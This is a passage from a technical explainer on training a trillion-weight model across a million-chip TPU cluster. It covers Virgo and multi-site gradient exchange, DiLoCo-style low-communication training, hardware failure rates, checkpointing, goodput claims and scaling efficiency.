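The first and third stages can take longer than the one over Virgo. Google engineers said in a 2020 Hot Chips tutorial that a reduce-scatter and an all-gather together take about as long as one all-reduce. Suppose each superpod is a 20 × 20 × 24 grid holding 24 copies of the model, each spread over 400 chips. Every chip then starts with five gigabytes of gradients. An all-reduce of that size around a ring of 24 chips takes about 24 milliseconds at ICI's speed, three times as long as the exchange over Virgo.

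Virgo's share is small because the chips do most of the adding before anything leaves the superpod. If they instead ran a single five-gigabyte all-reduce through Virgo among the 336 copies in the fabric, each chip would send about 10 gigabytes and the exchange would take 0.2 seconds.

The 8 milliseconds is a best case, with every link running at full speed, all the chips starting together and none having failed. It also leaves out the delay of each step around the ring, but even 10 microseconds for each of the 26 steps would add only about a quarter of a millisecond. Four-byte gradients would double the time.

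8 milliseconds is less than 1% of a training step that lasts a second, but 8% of one that lasts a tenth of a second. The chips can hide some of this time by sending gradients for some layers while still calculating others, and *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, in How To Scale Your Model, says that a cluster's performance depends on this overlap.

Mixture-of-experts traffic doesn't shrink this way, because chips can't sum tokens as they do gradients. If a model's experts were spread over several superpods, tokens would have to cross Virgo at no more than about a quarter of the rate ICI allows inside a 512-chip block.

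## How can one training job run across several sites?

One Virgo fabric connects 134,000 chips, so Google needs links between fabrics, and software that can use them, to reach a million. In *What's new with the Cross-Cloud Network at Next '26*, Enns (2026) says "enhancements in Pathways and JAX" join Virgo fabrics into a training cluster of more than a million TPUs, but doesn't describe the enhancements.

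### What Google has disclosed about the links

Google's engineers have described the network between sites in two ways. In April, Siman-Tov and Singh wrote that Jupiter is "also used to scale-across multiple sites". In May, Koley and Singh wrote that Virgo itself "can expand across multiple data centers", and described Jupiter as the link to storage and the wide-area network (WAN), which connects Google's campuses over long distances. These accounts could both be true if Virgo joins neighboring buildings, where Google can lay plenty of fiber, while Jupiter and the WAN carry traffic between campuses. Neither account specifies which network carries gradients between the fabrics of a million-chip job.

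Koley and Singh also write that Google distributes AI work "across multiple campuses over a WAN", because data is much easier to move than electrical power.

They don't give the capacity or length of any route between two TPU sites. They report that traffic on Google's WAN grew tenfold from 2020 to 2025, but don't say how much traffic there was in 2020. Their figure of 3.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) is for connections that customers use to bring their own data to Google Cloud, not for links between training sites. For scale, Enns says that Google's networking service for cloud customers handles up to 27 exabytes a month, which averages about 83 Tb/s.

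### How Pathways runs one program on many pods

Before Pathways, JAX ran a copy of the same program on every host server, and the copies could exchange data only over ICI. A JAX program therefore couldn't grow beyond one pod. Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022), in *Pathways*, replaced the many copies with a single controlling program, called the client, which can use chips in any pod. The process works like this:

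1. The researcher's program asks for a set of "virtual devices", for example a grid of a certain shape. A central resource manager assigns real chips to them.
2. The client turns the program into a graph. Each node is a compiled function, a block of work whose inputs and outputs have known sizes. A function that runs on 10,000 chips is still one node, so the graph stays small.
3. The client fills in the physical locations of the chips and adds the data transfers between them, including those between pods.
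4. A scheduler in each pod puts the work in a consistent order. This matters because a TPU can't interrupt a program once it has started. If chip A starts a job that needs chip B, while B starts a different job that needs A, both wait forever.
5. The hosts reserve memory and set up transfers for later functions while earlier ones are still running. They can do this because they know the sizes in advance.
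6. The chips do the work, exchanging data over ICI inside a pod and over the data center network between pods.

Most of the preparation happens while the chips are busy, so central control adds little delay if each computation is long enough. Barham and colleagues found that Pathways matched ordinary JAX on 128 TPUs when each computation lasted at least 2.3 milliseconds. On 2,048 TPUs, the minimum was 35 milliseconds. The two tests used different hardware setups, but if the minimum kept growing in proportion to the number of chips, a million chips would need computations of about 17 seconds each. The 2022 Pathways design probably couldn't have reached that scale unchanged.

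*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes one approach from Google. It divides a training job into separate workers and gives each its own Pathways client, so that no single client becomes a bottleneck. Pathways still allocates the chips and moves data between the workers, and the researcher sees a single job even though several programs control it.

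Barham and colleagues also trained two language models across pods, one with 64 billion weights and one with 136 billion. Each model was trained on two groups of TPUs joined only by the data center network. Each group calculated gradients, sent them to the other and then updated its copy of the model. Training ran at about 97% of the speed of a single group with the same total number of TPUs. This is good evidence that multi-pod training works, though the larger test used only 2,048 TPU cores and neither test measured traffic between distant sites.

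### Why data parallelism suits slow links

Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal takes five milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometers, no matter how much bandwidth the link has.

Tensor parallelism would be much slower across sites, because chips have to combine partial results in every layer before the next layer can start. In a model with 100 layers, even one exchange per layer in the forward pass and one in the backward pass would add 200 trips between sites, or a second of waiting per step.

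Pipeline parallelism would do better, because data crosses between sites only where one site's layers end and the next site's begin. In one test by Barham and colleagues, a 16-stage pipeline ran just as fast on four groups of 32 cores as on one group of 128. But the intermediate results for every token have to cross each boundary, so the traffic grows with the batch. Each site also needs a constant supply of work from its neighbors.

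With data parallelism, the sites exchange gradients only once per step. The size of each exchange depends on the number of weights, not the number of examples processed, so a bigger batch gives the chips more to do between exchanges without adding traffic. Because each site has a full copy of the model, it can keep training if an exchange is late or if the engineers choose to exchange less often. The copies' weights then diverge, which can affect how well the model learns.

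### Eight sites and a trillion weights

Suppose the trillion-weight model from the Virgo example trains on a million chips at eight sites, with 125,000 chips at each. The gradients again take up two terabytes, and the sites combine them as the superpods did over Virgo. Once the chips at a site have added up their gradients, each chip holds about 16 megabytes of the site's total. It then sends $2 \times 16 \times 7/8 = 28$ megabytes in an all-reduce with its seven counterparts at the other sites.

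If each of a site's 125,000 chips sends 28 megabytes, the site sends 3.5 terabytes, or 28 terabits. That takes 0.28 seconds at 100 Tb/s and 2.8 seconds at 10 Tb/s, compared with about 8 milliseconds for the exchange over Virgo among 14 superpods.

Signal delay adds to this. A ring of eight sites needs 14 steps, each including a trip to the next site. If neighboring sites are 1,000 kilometers apart, the delays total 70 milliseconds. The sites could instead send each part directly to the site that adds it up, which would send the total directly back. That needs only two trips, though some would be longer. Either way, limited bandwidth adds more time than signal delay at 10 Tb/s, and a comparable amount at several hundred Tb/s.

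Whether the chips have to wait depends on how long they spend computing. A common estimate is six arithmetic operations per weight for each training token, or six trillion per token here. Suppose each chip achieves 40% of its 8-bit peak, the utilization that *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) assumes for large models. A million chips would then process about 420 million tokens per second, and a batch of 100 million tokens would take 0.24 seconds.

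An exchange can overlap with only part of that time, because the chips produce gradients only in the backward pass, when they work out how each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass takes up roughly the last two-thirds of the step. The table includes the 70 milliseconds of signal delay and assumes that the exchange overlaps perfectly with the backward pass.

| Sending rate per site | Time for exchange | Time spent computing, 100-million-token batch | Time spent computing, billion-token batch |
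|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Tb/s | 2.87 s | 8% | 65% |
| 100 Tb/s | 0.35 s | 56% | 100% |
| 1,000 Tb/s | 0.10 s | 100% | 100% |

These are best cases because the gradients for the model's first layers arrive last, so some of the exchange always happens after the backward pass. A mixture-of-experts model would leave less time for the exchange. If it used a tenth of its weights for each token, the chips would finish the same batch in a tenth of the time but still have a trillion gradients to exchange.

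If the sites synchronize at every step, near-linear scaling to a million chips needs either very large batches or several hundred terabits per second of bandwidth from each site. Larger batches cost less than the extra bandwidth, but beyond some size, increasing them adds little to what the model learns per step.

The faster links are physically possible. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulates a 1,000-kilometer link that carries 52 billion 16-bit values per second on each wavelength of light, or about 0.83 Tb/s. At that rate, 100 Tb/s needs about 120 wavelengths, and 1,000 Tb/s needs about 1,200. One fiber can carry dozens of wavelengths, so even the higher rate would take a few dozen fibers in each direction. Google could build that between a handful of sites, but it hasn't said whether it has.

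### Synchronizing less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a training method that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, introduced in 2023. It has two levels of optimization:

1. All sites start from the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps, called inner steps. H might be 100.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The result is its outer gradient.
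4. The sites average their outer gradients and use the average to update the starting weights. This is the outer step, and all the sites continue from the result.

With M sites, the averaged outer gradient is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m\right)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the set of weights at site $m$ after its inner steps.

If a single weight starts at 5.0, four sites might move it to 4.8, 4.6, 4.9 and 4.7 after 100 inner steps. Their outer gradients are then 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.25. Averaging the models would set the weight to 4.75. DiLoCo instead treats 0.25 as a gradient and applies an optimizer with momentum, which also moves the weight partly in the direction of earlier updates. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper reports that this produces much better models than plain averaging.

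In the eight-site example, 100 inner steps would take about 24 seconds. Even at 10 Tb/s, pausing for 2.87 seconds to synchronize after those steps would leave the chips computing 89% of the time, compared with 8% if they synchronized at every step. But the sites still send everything at once, so the links are idle most of the time and become the bottleneck during each synchronization.

Douillard and colleagues made three changes in Streaming DiLoCo. They divided the model into fragments of several layers each and synchronized the fragments at different times. Each fragment still waits H steps between exchanges, but peak traffic is much lower. They also let the sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined update arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with what it has learned in the meantime. Finally, they compressed each value in the outer gradients to four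 bits but still added the values at 32-bit precision.

Douillard and colleagues simulated training models with 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion weights. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed links of about 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second (Gb/s) respectively, while Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 Gb/s at all three sizes. Their real training runs were smaller, with two copies of models ranging from 35 million to 4 billion weights, and they report quality similar to ordinary data parallelism.

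The method must store the starting weights and the outer optimizer's momentum, which adds about 66% to the memory used by the weights and inner optimizer. Most of this extra data can stay in the host servers' memory until a fragment is due, which reduces the extra memory on the chips to about 2% for a model with 100 billion weights.

These savings would change the requirements for a million chips. With 100-million-token batches and steps of 0.24 seconds, each site in the trillion-weight example would have to send data at these average rates:

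| How often each weight synchronizes | Bits per value | Average rate per site |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 16 | 117 Tb/s |
| Every 24 steps | 16 | 4.9 Tb/s |
| Every 24 steps | 4 | 1.2 Tb/s |
| Every 100 steps | 4 | 0.3 Tb/s |

Signal delay hardly matters in the last three rows, because 70 milliseconds is less than a third of one step and the sites keep training during that time.

It is less clear how far compression can go. When the Decoupled DiLoCo team trained a model with 2 billion weights, reducing precision from 16 bits to 4 raised its validation loss, a measure of its errors on data kept out of training, by only 0.09%. The loss rose by 32% at 2 bits and by 83% at 1 bit. Reddy found that a 70-million-weight language model tolerated 1-bit updates early in training. But that model was far from fully trained, and a tiny test model that Reddy trained to completion needed about 5 bits.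 Four bits looks like a sensible limit until someone tests lower precision on a large model late in training.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes synchronization further by replacing the full exchange between all sites with an approximate one that keeps differences between the sites small. In its experiments, chips spent much more time computing, but model quality ranged from "comparable" to a close match with DiLoCo.

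### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Streaming DiLoCo, a slow site still holds up the others, because every site has to contribute to each exchange. The Decoupled DiLoCo team removed that requirement in April 2026. Its system divides the chips into "learners", each of which trains its own copy of the model at its own speed. A program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared version:

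1. Each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has completed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer collects it from the learners that are ready. One is enough, but the syncer waits briefly for others if it can do so without delaying training.
3. The syncer combines the fragments, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and applies the outer optimizer.
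4. It sends the updated fragment back to the learners, which replace their own version when it arrives.

In the main experiments, the team used 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so one was due at every step. Each exchange had two steps to finish. The design also lets learners use different chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, mentions runs that combined TPU v6e and TPU v5p without losing quality. Google could in principle add older TPUs to a TPU 8t job in the same way.

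Douillard reports that Decoupled DiLoCo cuts the bandwidth required across eight data centers from 198 Gb/s to 0.84 Gb/s. Both figures come from a simulation of a model with 5 billion weights, using one-second steps and chips that compute 95% of the time. Only the Decoupled DiLoCo figure includes 4-bit compression. Without compression, the method needs 3.3 Gb/s, still a 60-fold saving.

The team compared model quality with ordinary data parallelism, using eight learners and no simulated hardware failures. The scores are average percentages on sets of text and vision tests:

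| Weights | Training tokens | Text: ordinary / Decoupled | Vision: ordinary / Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 / 54.4 | 38.2 / 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 / 69.8 | 58.7 / 58.8 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 / 64.9 | 50.6 / 52.1 |

The team describes the results as matching, which is fair for text. Vision scores were lower in all three shorter runs, by up to 2.1 points, but not in the two long ones. Longer training seems to remove this difference, and frontier models train for much longer than any of these. The team also says its findings on larger models agree with a 2025 study of DiLoCo's scaling laws by Charles and colleagues, and that performance improves predictably as models, batches and datasets grow. That supports using the method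 at larger scale, though a trillion weights is more than a hundred times the largest size in the table.

The number of learners may be another limit. Going from two learners to eight made no clear difference to a model with 2 billion weights, but with 16 its average vision score was 33.6, compared with 37.6 for eight. The team expects larger models and longer training to reduce this loss. A million TPU 8t chips need at least eight Virgo fabrics, so a job with one learner per fabric would need at least eight learners, which is the top of the range that worked well.

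The Decoupled DiLoCo team also tested the method over real distances, training a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in the American Midwest, South, West and Great Plains. According to Douillard, the connections between the regions ran at 2 to 5 Gb/s and training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. The team calls this "a somewhat contrived comparison", since anyone planning a large conventional run would arrange more bandwidth first. The more useful result is that the distributed learners trained at about the same speed as learners in a single data center. Each exchange was short enough to finish within one computing step.

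### Has Google linked these methods to the million chips?

Google hasn't publicly said that the million-chip cluster would use DiLoCo or any of its successors. The April posts by Vahdat, Vahdat and Lohmeyer, Gupta and Mugazambi, Siman-Tov and Singh and Enns don't mention DiLoCo, and neither does the May post by Koley and Singh, which repeats the claim of near-linear scaling to a million chips. Douillard's announcement came out one day after the TPU 8t launch but doesn't mention TPU 8t, Virgo or the million-chip figure. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper refers to "millions of simulated chips", but the team simulated the failures that would occur with that many chips and did the training on roughly a thousand.

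The two projects share Pathways, and the timing makes a connection plausible. Google has also trained Gemini models across several data centers, so it has experience synchronizing sites by other means. It could use conventional synchronization between nearby sites with very fast links and DiLoCo between distant ones.

The choice affects what "near-linear scaling" would mean. Vahdat's phrase most naturally refers to throughput in tokens per second, which can grow almost linearly when sites rarely synchronize, because they rarely wait for one another. But if their copies of the model drift apart and learn less from each token, the run needs more tokens to reach the same quality, and some of the apparent speedup is lost. The Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, on models with up to 9 billion weights, showed little or no such loss.

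## How does so large a job keep running when chips fail?

According to TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*, Vahdat told reporters at the April launch that "if any one chip fails, computation stops". In synchronized training, all the chips wait for the same all-reduce, so a failure in any one of a million chips can stop the job, as can a failed cable, switch or host server.

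### Stopped, slow, stuck or wrong

A chip that stops working is fairly easy to detect. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for training clusters, says slow components are harder to find because they still work, and that they can hold up a job for thousands of steps. ByteDance once traced a slowdown to a diagnostic routine that had accidentally removed a limit on its GPUs' clock settings, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025).

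In a hang, chips wait for a message that never arrives. *Mycroft* (2025) describes jobs that halt this way without any obvious alert, leaving the hardware idle until someone notices and restarts the jobs.

Silent errors can do the most damage. A defective chip gets its arithmetic wrong without reporting an error, and the all-reduce then spreads the mistake. If four chips hold 3, 5, 1 and 7, but the second wrongly sends 5,000, all four end up with a sum of 5,011 instead of 16. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta in which 32 neighboring weights, out of two trillion, jumped by more than ten million. Numerical faults interrupted that training job 37 times. Meta traced them all to seven servers, but some investigations took days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that the heavy load of training can expose defects that factory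 tests miss.

### How often would a million chips fail?

The usual starting point is Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, or one about every three hours. About 78% of them had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. The rate works out at one interruption per 50,700 hours of running for each GPU, or nearly six years. If chips fail independently, the time between interruptions for a whole job is

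$$\text{time between interruptions} = \frac{\text{chip-hours per interruption}}{\text{number of chips}}$$

At Llama 3's rate of interruptions per chip, a job on a million chips would be interrupted every three minutes, and a job on a 9,600-chip superpod about every five hours.

In newer data from Meta, Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. If each server has the usual eight GPUs, that is about 40% below Llama 3's rate. But at 100,000 GPUs they report one failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often as the smaller job's rate would predict. The larger cluster spans several buildings, and the extra network equipment may explain part of the difference.

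The most detailed public figures on TPU failures are for TPU v4. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports that 0.08% of v4's four-chip machines fail on an average day, along with 0.005% of ICI cables and 0.04% of optical circuit switches. A million chips would fill 250,000 such machines, and at the v4 rate 200 of them would fail on an average day.

The last two columns of the table give the longest restart that would keep losses to 3%. If every failure stops all the chips, a restart can take at most 3% of the time between failures anywhere in the job. If a failure stops only one superpod while the others continue, a restart can take up to 3% of the much longer time between failures in that superpod.

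| Failure data | Between failures, one superpod | Between failures, a million chips | Longest whole-job restart | Longest superpod restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 5.3 hours | 3.0 minutes | 5.5 seconds | 9.5 minutes |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 8.7 hours | 5.0 minutes | 9 seconds | 16 minutes |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 1.8 minutes | 3 seconds | 5.6 minutes |
| TPU v4, machines only | 12.5 hours | 7.2 minutes | 13 seconds | 22.5 minutes |

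The TPU row looks best partly because it leaves out cables, switches and software faults. TPU 8t could be more or less reliable than these systems, but it would have to be many times more reliable to change the overall conclusion.

Real restarts take far longer than a few seconds. Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to ten minutes at about 100,000 GPUs, even after much work to shorten them. Setting up the connections between GPUs alone took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves only 44% of the time for training. At a million chips, the next failure would usually happen before the restart finished. Google therefore has to prevent most faults from interrupting the job and confine the rest to a small part of it.

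### Finding the fault

On TPU v4, a monitoring program on every host continuously checks the four chips, their ICI links and their connection to the host. Before a job starts, each machine must also run a small sample workload successfully. For Virgo, Siman-Tov and Singh describe measurements taken less than a millisecond apart, automatic detection of stragglers and a new detector for hangs. They don't explain how the detectors work, but Meta's equivalent gives some idea of how they might work.

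When a job hangs, Meta's tool maps which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to the one blocking the rest. When a job slows down, the tool looks for the GPU that spends the least time in all-reduces, because the healthy GPUs start each all-reduce early and wait for the slow one. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them. Each analysis takes less than five seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs.

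### Routing around broken links

In a torus, data can travel around a broken link. If a link along the x axis fails, a chip can send its data one hop along the y axis, then along x in the neighboring row, and then back along y to the destination.

Zu and colleagues describe how Google used such detours on TPU v4 to work around failed optical switches, each of which disables a regular pattern of links across the pod. The detours lengthened training steps by 0.5% to 8.6% across nine of Google's workloads, and by 2.6% for the only large language model among them. Ring traffic slows the most, because neighboring chips that normally have a dedicated link must share one.

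TPU v4 sets its routes when a job starts and keeps them until the job ends, so a link that breaks partway through still interrupts the job. Vahdat says that TPU 8t reroutes around faulty ICI links while the job continues, which would remove one cause of restarts. Google hasn't said how much this rerouting slows a job on TPU 8t.

### Switching in spare chips

A dead chip needs a replacement. On TPU v4 the process goes like this:

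1. The monitoring program reports the fault to Borg, Google's scheduling system, which tells the job to save its state if it can and then stops it.
2. Borg chooses a healthy cube of 64 chips from anywhere in the pod.
3. The optical circuit switches turn their mirrors to connect the new cube in place of the old one.
4. The new cube goes through its health check, and software sets up the ICI routes.
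5. The job loads its last saved state and continues.

ServeTheHome describes much the same sequence for TPU 8t. The mirrors move in milliseconds, but the other steps take much longer, so optical switching shortens an interruption without preventing it.

Replacing a whole cube because of one bad chip also removes 63 good ones from the job. Vasudev and Pichika (2026) calculate in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* that an Ironwood superpod has at least 130 of its 144 cubes, or 8,320 of its 9,216 chips, fully working for 95% of the month. Smaller jobs can use the other cubes, including the working chips in damaged ones.

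Google says the same approach is the blueprint for TPU 8. If each TPU 8t superpod also met its guarantee 95% of the time, about five of the 104 superpods in a million-chip job would be below it at any moment. The optical switches can't make up the shortfall with cubes from another superpod, because they connect cubes only within their own. A job that required an identical slice from every superpod could therefore seldom run at that size.

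### Saving progress

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights and the other data that training needs to continue. After a failure, the job returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the work since then. Saving often wastes time on saving, and saving rarely wastes time on repeated work. If each save pauses the job for $C$ seconds, saves are $\tau$ seconds apart and failures are $M$ seconds apart, the share of time lost is roughly

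$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}$$

The second term has a 2 because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when $\tau = \sqrt{2CM}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2C/M}$.

At Llama 3's failure rate, $M$ is 182 seconds for a million chips. If saving pauses the job for one second, the best plan is to save every 19 seconds, which wastes about 10% of the time even if restarts are instant. Losing only 3% would require pauses shorter than a tenth of a second.

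Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* is more optimistic. It assumes nearly the same failure rate, one per 50,000 GPU-hours, but argues that keeping checkpoints in the GPUs' own memory makes training possible on more than a million of them. With data parallelism, a failed group of chips can fetch the current weights from a healthy group's copy, so the job loses at most the step in progress. That solves the problem of repeated work, but the system still needs time to find the fault and reconnect the chips.

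Google's software is also designed to shorten the restart itself. According to *Elastic training with Pathways*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source training code MaxText, the controlling program keeps running when a slice fails, so it doesn't have to compile the model again. The software also marks each checkpoint as complete only after writing all the data, so a job never restarts from a half-written one.

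### Network failures and wrong answers

Network links fail too. *MCCL* cites an estimate that if the link between each GPU and its switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour. At the same rate, a cluster of a million chips with one link each would have its first failure in less than three minutes.

Virgo's parallel planes are meant to make such failures less harmful. In a network with four planes, a chip that loses one link keeps three-quarters of its bandwidth. The exchange between 14 superpods would then take about 10 milliseconds instead of 8, and the job could continue. Adding planes adds links that can break, but each broken link removes a smaller share of a chip's bandwidth.

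Google tests separately for chips that run at full speed but give wrong answers, which none of these measures catch. In June 2026 Jouppi and colleagues described two kinds of test built into Ironwood. One runs known calculations through the matrix unit, before a chip enters service and while it is in use. The other repeats randomly chosen calculations on a different part of the chip's vector unit while that part is idle, and compares the answers. Google says the second test doesn't slow the chip down and has found defective chips that every other test missed. ServeTheHome reports that TPU 8t adds further tests during idle cycles.

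### Continuing with fewer slices

As a last resort, the job can continue without the failed chips. Google's *What happens when one machine dies* describes two options for a job that loses a slice. In "pause and resume", the whole job waits for a replacement. In "replica resize", the remaining slices reload the last checkpoint and continue at reduced speed, and the job returns to full size when a replacement is ready. At a million chips, only replica resize is realistic, because some slice would nearly always be missing.

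Google used this approach, which it calls elasticity, to train Gemini 2.5. According to the model's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google synchronized TPU v5p pods in multiple data centers at every training step. When hardware failed, the job dropped the affected slice and lost tens of seconds. Without elasticity, it would have waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines. While the slice recovered, the job ran at about 97% of its normal speed.

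Google also changed how it deals with silent errors. In earlier large runs, engineers could need many hours to find a faulty machine, and then had to repeat all the steps it might have corrupted. For Gemini 2.5, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the chips' intermediate values to see where they differed. It usually identified a faulty chip within minutes. About 0.25% of steps were repeated, and 6% of those involved real hardware errors, or about one step in 6,700 overall.

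The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. Dropping and restoring slices took about half of the other 6.6%, or about two minutes per hour, and rare cases where elasticity failed took the rest. At 30 to 40 seconds per interruption, two minutes would cover three or four interruptions an hour, which fits the report's statement that hardware failures interrupted the run "multiple times per hour".

Google didn't disclose how many chips it used. At Llama 3's failure rate, even two interruptions an hour would imply about 100,000 chips. Either the run used at least that many chips, or its hardware caused more interruptions per chip than Meta's did. The second possibility would be a problem for a million-chip cluster, because if 50,000 chips had three interruptions an hour, a million chips would have one every minute at the same rate.

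Even at Llama 3's rate of interruptions per chip, a job on a million chips would be interrupted about 20 times an hour. If the system took 30 seconds to reconfigure each time, as in the Gemini 2.5 run, the job would lose 16% of its time to reconfiguration alone. The report says Google designed its system for the higher failure rates of much larger jobs, but to keep losses to 3%, the system would have to reconfigure in about five seconds.

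### Letting the other chips continue

The remaining possibility is that the other chips keep running without a pause when one fails. Salpekar and colleagues came closer to this by restarting only the group of GPUs that contains the fault. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three, which they calculate would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%. A three-minute stall would still be far too long for a million chips.

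Decoupled DiLoCo, the Google method in which separate learners synchronize loosely, goes further. A failed chip interrupts its own learner while the others keep training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives modeled goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training:

| Method | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
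|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronized, no elasticity | 72% | 57% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronized, elastic | 88% | 80% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 98% | 93% | 86% |

The model assumes that each chip causes one interruption a year, a figure the team chose arbitrarily. Llama 3's GPUs each caused one about every six years. At that rate, a million real chips would cause as many interruptions as about 173,000 simulated ones. For that many simulated chips, the table suggests a goodput of roughly 87% with elastic synchronized training and close to 98% with eight learners.

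The failures did little harm to the trained model. A model with 5 billion weights, trained with eight learners at the failure rate simulated for 1.2 million chips, scored the same on text tests as one trained without failures and 0.2 points lower on vision tests.

### The 97% target

Vahdat's launch post says Google engineered TPU 8t "to target over 97%" goodput. TechTarget's article also calls it a target, but adds that "this was achieved" through better fault handling, which could make readers think Google had measured it. Google has not published a goodput measurement for TPU 8t at a million chips.

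Nor does the post give the size of job to which the target applies. It mentions monitoring "tens of thousands of chips", which would suit a job on a few superpods. At that scale 97% is plausible, as published results from other systems show:

| Training job | Chips | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, over three months | 9,600 GPUs | 97% |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 GPUs | Over 90% |
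| Meta's later job | About 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% |
| Gemini 1.0 | Not disclosed | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Not disclosed | 93.4% |

The ByteDance figure comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The Gemini 1.0 figure comes from Google's report *Gemini* (2023), which says faster recovery had raised goodput from 85%. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini 1.0 model, on TPU v4 superpods in several data centers.

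Jouppi and colleagues note that the Gemini 1.0 run was smaller than the Gemini 2.5 run, so Google's goodput fell as its jobs grew. In June 2026 they still used Gemini 2.5's 93% goodput as their example of training across data centers. To reach 97% on a million-chip job, Google would have to reverse that decline at a much larger scale.

The percentages also depend on what counts as useful time. Gemini 2.5's 93.4% includes all the time its chips spent computing, even though about 4.5% of the steps were repeats or were later discarded by engineers debugging the model. Without those steps, the figure would be about 89%. The 93.4% figure also counts time with a slice missing as fully productive, whereas the Decoupled DiLoCo figures subtract the missing capacity.

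On a million chips, a 3% loss is equivalent to leaving 30,000 chips idle, more than three superpods. Goodput, as Jouppi and colleagues define it, compares a job only with its own speed in normal operation, so a cluster could meet Google's target, losing almost no time to failures, and still train slowly because its chips spend much of each step waiting for data.

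## Does training speed grow in proportion to the number of chips?

Engineers measure how close a cluster comes to linear scaling by its scaling efficiency, which compares the work per chip in a large job with the work per chip in a smaller baseline job:

$$E = \frac{R_N / N}{R_0 / N_0}$$

Here $R_N$ is the throughput of $N$ chips, for example in tokens per second, and $R_0$ is the throughput of the $N_0$ chips in the baseline. If 1,000 chips process 1 million tokens per second and 4,000 chips process 3.6 million, the efficiency is 90%.

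The ratio leaves out any loss the baseline already had, so engineers also report model FLOP/s utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. A cluster that stays at 20% MFU as it grows scales perfectly, even though it trains slowly for its size.

### Weak and strong scaling

In weak scaling, each chip gets the same amount of data per step however many chips there are, so doubling the chips doubles the batch. In strong scaling, the total work stays fixed and the aim is to finish it sooner by adding chips. Strong scaling is harder because each chip has less to compute between exchanges, while the gradients it has to exchange don't shrink in proportion.

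Google's published tests of "near-linear" scaling have usually measured weak scaling. Google Cloud used the phrase for TPU v5p tests with a fixed batch per chip. In one of them, the model also gained experts as the cluster grew from 64 to 512 chips. Neither Vahdat nor Gupta and Mugazambi specified which kind of scaling they meant for TPU 8t. But Google Cloud also advertises that a million-chip cluster can "turn months of training into weeks", which is a promise of strong scaling. Good weak scaling doesn't guarantee that, because the model may learn little more per step from bigger batches.

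Public results on strong scaling come mostly from MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark. It measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy, as Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, explains. The cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, on three sizes of Nvidia cluster. It gives the times in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), a collection of companies' own statements:

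| GPUs | Minutes to target | Efficiency against 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 90% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 69% |

CoreWeave called this near-linear, so the term can include a loss of nearly a third. In the same document, Cisco reports 76–80% efficiency when it doubled the number of GPUs training language models with 8 and 20 billion weights. Its network gave each GPU 400 gigabits per second, about as much as each TPU 8t reportedly gets from Virgo.

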